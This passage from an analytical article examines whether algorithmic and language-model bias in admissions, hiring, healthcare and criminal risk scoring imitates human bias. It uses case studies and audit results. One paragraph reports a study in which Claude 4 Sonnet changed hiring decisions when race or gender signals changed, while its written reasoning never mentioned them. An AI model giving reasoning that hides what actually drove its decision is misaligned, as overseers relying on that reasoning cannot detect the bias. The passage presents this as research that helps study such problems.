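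St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, a member of staff, Dr Franglen, analysed in the 1970s how the admissions staff chose whom to interview and wrote a program to do the same. He modified it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all of the initial selection.

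The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and used it in the score. Women and members of racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality about the program in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school had about 2,000 applicants and held about 500 interviews a year, and as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

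The program's close match to the panel's gradings is strong evidence that it imitated the panel faithfully. Franglen adjusted the program by hand instead of letting it learn from data, but he still used those gradings as the target, and the school knew how closely the program matched them. Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias that already existed.

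The correlation alone doesn't prove this, however. Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to some group, and the panel grades them just as it grades everyone else. The program copies the panel's grades perfectly, except that it takes 0.8 standard deviations off the grade of everyone in the group. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a grade from the average, so this is a heavy penalty.) The correlation between the two sets of grades is then

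1 / √(1 + 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.95

A program could therefore reach the top of the reported range and still discriminate, even if the panel it imitated didn't discriminate at all. That probably isn't what happened at St George's, since Franglen took his rules from the staff's own choices and had no obvious reason to invent a penalty. But settling the question would require comparing the panel's gradings with the program's scores for the same applicants, broken down by sex and origin, and the editorial gives no such comparison. The measurement was also seven years old when the lecturers complained. Nobody can say whether the selectors of 1986 would have made the same choices, because the computer had taken over the first round.

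Whether anything went wrong depends on the standard. The program may have succeeded in saving work and removing inconsistencies between selectors, as the school hoped, but it was discriminatory under the Race Relations Act. Consistency may also have made things worse for some people. An applicant with a foreign surname might once have reached a sympathetic selector, but the program applied the same rule every time.

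The problem wasn't apparent from the school's intake. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without the share of minority applicants, which nobody could find out at the time because the form had no question about ethnicity.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The evidence that Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool copied human bias is much weaker than the evidence for St George's, though the more recent case looks similar. Almost everything known about the tool comes from five unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began building it in 2014. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location,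 and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not scoring candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. By the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team.

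Dastin's report and the AI Incident Database's entry on the tool both describe the inputs, ten years of résumés mostly from men, but not the label. The models may have learned to predict whom Amazon's recruiters had hired, how well employees later performed, or how closely a résumé resembled those of past candidates.

A shortage of women in the data doesn't by itself show that recruiters preferred men, or even explain the tool's behaviour. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and unbiased recruiters hire a tenth of each group, 80 men and 20 women. Twenty of the women, including 2 of those hired, use the word "women's" on their résumés. A model that predicts hiring should treat the word as neutral, because a tenth of the applicants who used it were hired, the same rate as for other applicants. A model that scores résumés by their resemblance to successful ones would mark the word down, because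 only 2 of the 100 successful résumés contain it. The second model would discriminate against women even though the recruiters did not.

There is also some evidence that the tool did not imitate Amazon's recruiters accurately. Dastin's sources said that it often recommended unqualified people for many kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random. The recruiters presumably chose better than that, so a tool that had accurately learned their choices would have too. It may have learned a crude preference for men from their decisions but not most of the other things they looked for, in which case its gender gap could have been larger or smaller than theirs.

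At St George's, agreement with the selectors was measured and the figure became public. Amazon may have measured the same thing, but it has not published a figure. The reported facts support the claim that Amazon's tool learned gendered patterns from old résumés, but they only weakly support the further claim that it copied Amazon's recruiters. To test that further claim, an investigator would need to know the label the tool was trained to predict and the rates at which recruiters had advanced men and women with comparable résumés.

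It isn't clear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Cost in place of illness

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

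For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to one of the most widely used health-risk algorithms. They obtained its inputs, scores and the label it was trained to predict, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

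In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, so an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would inevitably underestimate how ill Black patients were. In terms of the identity introduced earlier, M − T was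 small, and nearly all of the error came from the difference between the target and the intended behaviour.

To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% of risk:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
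|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. It also made predictions of total cost less accurate, which matters only if the programme is meant to find expensive patients.

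The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the rest of the process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

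The paper's best-known figure is Obermeyer and colleagues' estimate that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no model can know in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

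This is the strongest evidence of specification failure among the four cases, because the researchers knew the label, changed it while holding the rest of the method fixed, and saw the disparity shrink. The developer said it aimed to identify complex health needs, and cost was a poor measure of them. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme was partly meant to save money, so the label was more defensible by a purely financial standard. Even by that standard, avoidable cost may have been a better choice, since these programmes save money by preventing medical crises but increase spending on things like primary care.

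Human behaviour still affected the label. Black patients may cost less because poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, because they have less reason to trust doctors, or because doctors treat them differently. To that extent, the algorithm passed on the effects of human discrimination. But nobody had trained it to choose patients as a doctor would, so calling it an imitation of doctors would be misleading.

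The doctors who made enrolment decisions had seen the algorithm's output, so there is no proper human baseline showing whom they would have chosen without it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling the same number from each band of scores without regard to race would have produced 18.3%, while picking the patients in each band with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their own test gives P = 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so it could easily be chance.

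### Re-arrest in place of crime

A health researcher can check the cost of treating a patient against a count of the patient's illnesses. A similar check is much harder to find for crime, because the police never learn of many offences. This limits what anyone can conclude about COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

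ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared defendants' scores from 2013 and 2014 with what they did next. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, matched the scores to court and jail records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The table below gives its results for the 7,214 people with two years of records, with the last row calculated from its counts.

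| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: scored 5 or more, among those not re-arrested | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate: scored below 5, among those re-arrested | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Re-arrested, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |
| Re-arrested, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

Northpointe based its defence on the third row. A score of 5 or more meant about the same chance of re-arrest for a Black defendant as for a White one, so a judge could read it the same way for both. ProPublica answered that the scores looked very different to defendants, particularly those the program wrongly classified as future criminals.

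Both sides had their figures right, and simple arithmetic connects them. Let p be the share of a group that the police re-arrest, m the false negative rate, and v the share of those scoring 5 or more who go on to be re-arrested. A proportion p(1 − m) of the group scores 5 or more and is re-arrested. For each person like that, (1 − v)/v people score 5 or more and are not. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who are not re-arrested, gives

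false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Combining the White defendants' v and m with the Black defendants' re-arrest rate of 51% raises the false positive rate from 23% to 38%, most of the way to the Black defendants' 45%. Much of the disparity that ProPublica found therefore depends on p, which measures re-arrests.

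In an invented example, 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime. The police arrest 30 of the 40 in the first group, whose neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, and 20 of the 40 in the second. A program that predicted re-arrest perfectly would rate the first group as riskier, 30% against 20%, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. It would have no false positives or false negatives in either group, and v would be 100% for both. Neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's would show a problem, because both measure accuracy against re-arrest, not reoffending.

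COMPAS plausibly suffered from a specification failure, with arrest as a bad proxy for crime, but the evidence for this is weak. The dispute was about how to divide up errors in predicting re-arrest, and neither side measured how far re-arrest departs from offending. ProPublica does quote a study of a different risk score that raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism. To test this for COMPAS, an investigator would need an independent estimate of offending by race and Northpointe's training records, since the company's stated aim and validation studies don't establish what label it used to build the score.

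ProPublica's figures give even less support to the other two diagnoses. They don't compare COMPAS with judges' own predictions, so they can't show whether it made the mistakes that judges make. People with high scores in Broward County were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low scores, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's own study. This is a faint sign of poor generalisation, but weaker prediction overall doesn't explain a racial gap.

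ProPublica also made a mistake in building its dataset that inflated the two-year re-arrest rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting the mistake lowered the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates but more on figures that depend on how many people were re-arrested, so the last two rows of the table are less reliable than the first two.

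### When biased people decide which cases enter the data

Past prejudice often affects which cases have a label at all. A company knows how well its employees perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that a program trained on a prejudiced employer's records may not inherit the prejudice. Under certain conditions, the more biased people are against a group, the more a program trained on the resulting data favours it, which the paper calls *bias reversal*.

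Suppose 100 men and 100 women with identical résumés apply for a job. A manager interviews them all and correctly sorts them into excellent, good, and weak applicants, but nobody records the interviews. Each group has 20 excellent applicants with a 90% chance of doing the job well, 40 good applicants with a 60% chance, and 40 weak applicants with a 30% chance. On average, 54% of each group would do well.

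The manager hires any man whose chance of doing well is at least 50%, but is prejudiced against women and requires at least 70% for them. The company therefore hires 60 excellent and good men, of whom 18 + 24 = 42 do well. It hires only the 20 excellent women, of whom 18 do well.

A developer now trains a program on these records, with sex among the inputs. What it learns depends on the label and on which applicants are in the data:

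| Label | Applicants in the training data | Prediction for men | Prediction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the job well | Hired only | 42/60 = 70% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Hired | All | 60/100 = 60% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Hired and did the job well | All | 42/100 = 42% | 18/100 = 18% |

The program in the first row favors women. If the manager had been fair, the program would have predicted 70% for both groups, so the manager's past prejudice against women causes their advantage now. The program in the second row imitates the manager. In the third row, the developer counted everyone the manager rejected as a failure, which reintroduces the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth prove that programs of the second and third kinds inherit the bias. All three companies could truthfully say they trained their program on "past hiring data".

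The general argument is short. Let μ be the average chance of success among applicants with a given résumé, and let u be what the interview adds to or subtracts from it for a particular person. The manager hires people when μ + u ≥ c + b, where c is the usual bar and b is the extra demanded of women. A program trained on the people hired then predicts

μ + the average of u among those with u ≥ c + b − μ

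Increasing b removes the women with the lowest u from the data, so the average u of those who remain stays the same or rises. In the example, μ is 54 percentage points and u is +36, +6 or −24. The average u of the men hired is (20 × 36 + 40 × 6)/60 = 16, and adding μ gives 70%. The average for the women hired is 36, which gives 90%.

Both predictions are too high for applicants in general, and the error is larger for women. The program has learned a pattern that holds for the women the manager hired and applied it to women the manager would have rejected. This is misgeneralisation as defined here. An auditor who found that the program favoured women might conclude that the company's managers had favoured them too, when in fact the managers had disfavoured them.

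Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches, where prejudice adds cases to the training data. In this example, officers search White pedestrians only when their behaviour looks suspicious, but search Black pedestrians on weaker grounds. The searches of Black pedestrians then include more innocent people, so a program trained to predict whether a search finds contraband rates Black pedestrians as lower risks than it would if the police had been fair.

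Rambachan and Roth tested this with records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. The officers' stated reasons for each stop stood in for the unrecorded interview. The researchers created bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened, applying a lower threshold to African Americans than to White people. As they increased the bias, a program trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Programs trained to predict the search itself, or a search that found contraband, put more of them there. This confirms that the effect can appear in realistic data, but it doesn't show how often real prejudice has this effect, because the researchers imposed the bias according to their own model.

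The reversal occurs only under certain conditions. The manager's private information from the interviews must have predictive value. If it had none, the women hired would be no better than the women rejected, and all the predictions would be 54%. The prejudice must also act as a higher bar for women. Rambachan and Roth note that stereotypes, or judgments that are less accurate for one group, might give different results. If the program can't use sex as an input, the outcome depends on how well the other inputs predict sex.

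In an office, the condition most likely to fail is that the label must be unbiased. Suppose the same manager writes the performance reviews and gives credit to only 12 of the 18 women who did well. The prediction for women falls from 90% to 60%, below the 70% for men, and the program disfavours women after all. Obermeyer and colleagues mention supervisors' ratings as a label that race and gender bias can affect.

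Bias reversal also provides weak evidence about the label Amazon used. If the label had accurately recorded past employees' performance, and Amazon's recruiters had held women to a higher standard, the tool would probably have favoured women. Dastin's sources said it was biased against them. One explanation is that the label was the recruiters' decisions, which Rambachan and Roth describe as a common choice for hiring algorithms. But biased performance reviews, or a score for resemblance to past résumés, would also explain it.

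## Audits that put models and people through the same test

It is hard to tell from past decisions how recruiters treat comparable applicants, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. In an *audit study*, researchers instead submit invented applicants who differ only in one signal, such as the name at the top of a résumé, so any consistent difference in the decisions must come from that signal. A language model can read the same résumés as a recruiter, so an audit can in principle measure both the model's gap (M) and the human baseline (H) on the same scale.

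### The paired résumé test

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé an African-American-sounding or a White-sounding name, so neither group had better résumés on average. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an applicant with a White name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15.

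*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes a much larger version, with more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The researchers aimed to send each job four pairs of applications over several days. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other features of the applications.

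Firms varied widely around this average. The standard deviation of the race gap between firms was 1.9 points, and the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was nearly zero, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A model could therefore match the average across employers without behaving like any particular employer.

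### Fourteen models screen the pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a close copy of this test on fourteen language models. They used about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs, sampled to match the mix of firms in the 2022 experiment. For each posting they created four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, and with names from the lists used in the earlier experiments, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They gave the model the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, and it judged the two applicants in each pair separately.

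The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023. It said yes to only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named applicant in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs it treated both applicants alike, so those pairs cancel out of the gap:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12%

To find out whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the split pairs. If names made no difference, each split would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either applicant. In 1,396 tosses the expected number of heads is 698, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance:

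510² / (953 + 443) = 260,100 / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. With the small correction the researchers applied, the statistic is 185.6. The test treats all pairs as independent, but each posting has four pairs, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole postings, which barely changed the result.

The table gives the results for all the models. Positive gaps favour White names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women.

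| Model | Said yes (race test) | Race gap in points (95% interval) | Split pairs: White only / Black only | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |
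| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 / 881 | no result |
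| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour White names. Nine of the other thirteen favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results, those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models.

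The gender test used 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, and take this as a sign that one feature of post-training shifts both. But the pattern depends on a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both results, and −0.07, practically zero, when that model is excluded.

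### Did GPT-3.5-turbo copy employers?

If GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to treat applicants as employers do, its race gap should be about the same size as theirs. The model's gap was 2.12 points, and the headline figure for employers in the 2022 experiment by Kline and colleagues is 2.1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's gap was larger because they compare it with a human gap of 1.6, which they attribute to the same experiment.

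Gao and colleagues describe 1.6 as the gap within employers, after adjusting for employer and occupation. That adjustment should hardly change the gap, because nearly every job received equal numbers of Black and White names. Kline and colleagues do report 1.6 for other quantities, including one estimate of the standard deviation between firms, so Gao and colleagues may have mixed up the figures. The choice of figure affects the diagnosis, because GPT-3.5-turbo was a third more biased than employers if their gap is 1.6, but statistically indistinguishable from them if it is 2.1.

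On gender, however, the same model and the same employers don't match. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Kline and colleagues found no average difference and could rule out one larger than about 0.6 points in either direction. A model that had copied these employers should also show little or no average gender gap. The two models with no clear gender gap are much closer to the human average, yet nobody would take that as evidence that they had copied employers.

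Even the match on race depends on how one measures it, because employers and the model had such different callback rates. Employers contacted 24% of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%, probably in part because it evaluated each applicant separately and had no limited number of interviews to give out. Employers contacted applicants with White names 9% more often than those with Black names, while the model accepted them only about 2% more often. But employers rejected applicants with Black names 3% more often than those with White names, and the model rejected them about a quarter more often. The model was thus less biased than employers by the ratio of callbacks, equally biased by the difference in percentage points, and much more biased by the ratio of rejections.

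Another problem for the imitation explanation is that employers seldom publish whom they called back, so a base model trained on web text has little direct record of their choices to learn from. It could have picked up a preference for White names indirectly, as the program in the word-association study did. But then it would have been imitating the people who wrote the text instead of recruiters, and the match with the recruiters' 2.1 points would be partly luck.

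The reversed gaps in later models are fairly good evidence that the models did not simply copy employers, at least on race. Kline and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all 108 firms treated White names at least as well as Black ones, so it is hard to see which large employers a model could have copied to favour Black names. The gender reversals are weaker evidence because some firms, especially clothing shops, did favour women.

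A model whose gap is the reverse of employers' may still have copied its bias from other people. Suppose the people who rated answers during post-training preferred answers that gave disadvantaged groups the benefit of the doubt. A model that learned this preference would have imitated its raters accurately, even though its results differed from employers'.

Gao and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that early models reproduced the pro-White patterns in their training text, post-training then overcorrected, and developers have since moved towards neutrality. Their data fit the first two steps but don't establish them. Their only 2023 data come from GPT-3.5-turbo, and one model isn't enough to show what that generation was like. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so its gap might not come from the original training text.

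The third step has less support. OpenAI's models go from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Meta's two Llama models, released a few months apart, differ by almost 3 points. The cause of the reversal remains an inference because the models differ in size, developer and training data as well as release date, and the audit includes no base models, which could show what a model did before post-training.

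### Equal gaps, different decisions

Two screeners can have the same average gap but treat applicants unequally in mostly different cases. Suppose recruiters assess 1,000 pairs of applicants and call back only the White applicant in 60 pairs and only the Black applicant in 40, a gap of 2 percentage points. A model assesses the same pairs and produces the same counts, so its gap is also 2 points. If its choices are unrelated to the recruiters', only about 4 of its 60 White-only pairs will be among the recruiters' 60, because 60 × 60 / 1,000 = 3.6. If the model has learned the recruiters' habits, the overlap should be far larger.

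Case-by-case agreement is therefore stronger evidence of imitation than a matching average. Many unrelated processes can produce the same average, but it is difficult to predict which applicants people will treat unequally without having learned something about how those people decide. The comparison has to concentrate on the pairs that people treated unequally, since a model and a recruiter will agree about many other applicants just by recognising a strong résumé. Even the close correlation at St George's did not rule out a penalty that the panel never applied.

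Recruiters also disagree with one another, and the same recruiter may decide differently on another day. Nobody should expect a model to predict recruiters' choices better than other recruiters can, so a good human baseline needs at least two people to judge each case.

Gao and colleagues did not compare the models' decisions with employers' in this way. They couldn't have done it pair by pair, because Kline and colleagues randomized each applicant's age, school and work history, so employers in the 2022 experiment never received two applications that differed only in name. But a comparison by type of firm looks feasible, since the models saw each employer's name. Kline and colleagues found larger race gaps in car sales and servicing and smaller ones among federal contractors. If GPT-3.5-turbo had learned how American employers behave, its gap should vary in the same direction. If its gap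 were about 2 points everywhere, a general preference for certain names would be the better explanation.

An average gap near zero can also hide many inconsistent decisions. GPT-oss-120b had a race gap of only 0.16 points, but it approved one applicant and rejected the other in 2,803 pairs, more than any other model except Llama-3.1-8B. It approved so few applicants that these split pairs make up about 60% of the pairs in which either applicant succeeded. When it approved an applicant, it rejected the other member of the pair, with identical qualifications, about 45% of the time. In the split pairs, it rejected applicants with Black and White names almost equally often.

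Some of this may come from the model's response to individual names, or from unstable answers, rather than from race. Gao and colleagues used a setting that makes a model always choose its most likely answer, which should make results repeatable, but identical requests can still produce different outputs. GPT-oss-120b also accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, with no explanation for the difference. A useful control would give the same résumé two White names, or submit it twice with the same name, and count how often the decision changed.

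Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names within each combination of race and sex, which suggests that employers were reacting mainly to the group that a name signalled. The same analysis of the models' answers would show whether the models also react mainly to the group.

### Other questions and other prompts

A model can favour women in one researcher's test and men in another's. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries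 $899 higher for men on average, although it had favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback test.

Besides a name, each version had a title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and some stereotyped wording, so that a man might be called a "technical lead" and a woman with the same career a "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated these effects using 300 of the résumés and four of the models. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest.

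The salary result looks more like imitation than the callback result does, possibly because of the question itself. Estimating a salary may mean predicting what employers will pay. If employers pay men more for the same work, an accurate prediction will include that difference. Choosing whom to interview is a decision, and developers have had good reason to train models not to discriminate in decisions. Testing this possible explanation would require recruiters' salary estimates for the same résumés, which the experiment did not collect.

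Results have varied for years. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which female-associated names were favoured in only 11.1% of cases. The study tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a program can search for résumés resembling a job description. These models don't answer questions as chatbots do, so the study is weak evidence about later chatbots. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. That combination is hard to explain as a general preference for every disadvantaged group.

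Changing the prompt can affect measured bias more than changing the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no race or gender gap when they used simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, race and gender gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a race gap of only 0.37 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but that audit used different résumés as well as different prompts.

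Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's statements about wanting people from all backgrounds, which suggests that the models were not mainly responding to those statements. Asking the models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender signal changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

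Karvonen and Marks also showed that models can display racial bias without seeing names. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges. A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige. But the researchers had separately identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to race, and neutralising those patterns greatly reduced the gap. This indicates that the models were inferring race and using it, but not whether they learned to do so from web text, from raters or in some other way.

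The realistic prompts are more relevant for comparing models with people, because recruiters always work for a particular company with a particular number of jobs to fill. With those prompts, the models moved further from employers' behaviour. The difference between M and H therefore depends on the prompt, so an investigator has to test the model with the prompt that was in use at the time of the incident. Commercial hiring products may also add their own rules or training, so an audit of a general chatbot can't establish what happened in a case such as the current lawsuit against Workday, a maker of screening software.

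### Real candidates and right answers

Paired audits isolate the response to a signal, such as a name, from everything else that could produce a gap. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) instead hid names and other personal details in about 10,000 real applications, which left the other differences between candidates in place. They then compared how often models gave candidates from each group a high score. GPT-4o did so for 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of White candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates.

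These figures are compatible with the paired audits. Real candidates differ in experience and education, and those differences may reflect unequal opportunities, so a model that ignored names could still select groups at different rates. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a hiring model that performed best in their comparison. They also don't report how often employers chose candidates from each group, so their results can't show whether the models' gaps resembled human ones.

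Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, object to using people as the baseline. Recruiters make mistakes and have prejudices, so a model that agrees with them may be wrong in the same way. To establish right answers without recruiters, the researchers used language models to write a résumé that met every requirement in a real job description. They then made a worse version by removing some required qualifications and a better one by adding some preferred ones. To create equally good candidates, they reworded a résumé and attached different signals of race and gender. A model passed this test if it declined to choose between them.

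Larger and newer models were generally better at choosing the stronger candidate, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs. Models did not reliably decline to choose when the candidates were equal, and in some occupations, such as software engineering, some favoured Black candidates and women. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction.

Castleman and colleagues ask whether a decision is correct, and the objection to human baselines is right for that question. In the notation used earlier, their test measures M − I, with I set by the qualifications in the job description, while a human baseline measures M − H. An employer deciding whether to buy a screening program mostly needs M − I, but an investigator who wants to know whether the program's bias came from people needs M − H, even though the people were wrong.

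### Moral choices

The clearest case of models differing from people comes from outside hiring. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares four chatbots with people on moral questions. "Amplified" here means stronger than in people, not stronger than in the training data. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first of the study's four experiments gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative American sample.

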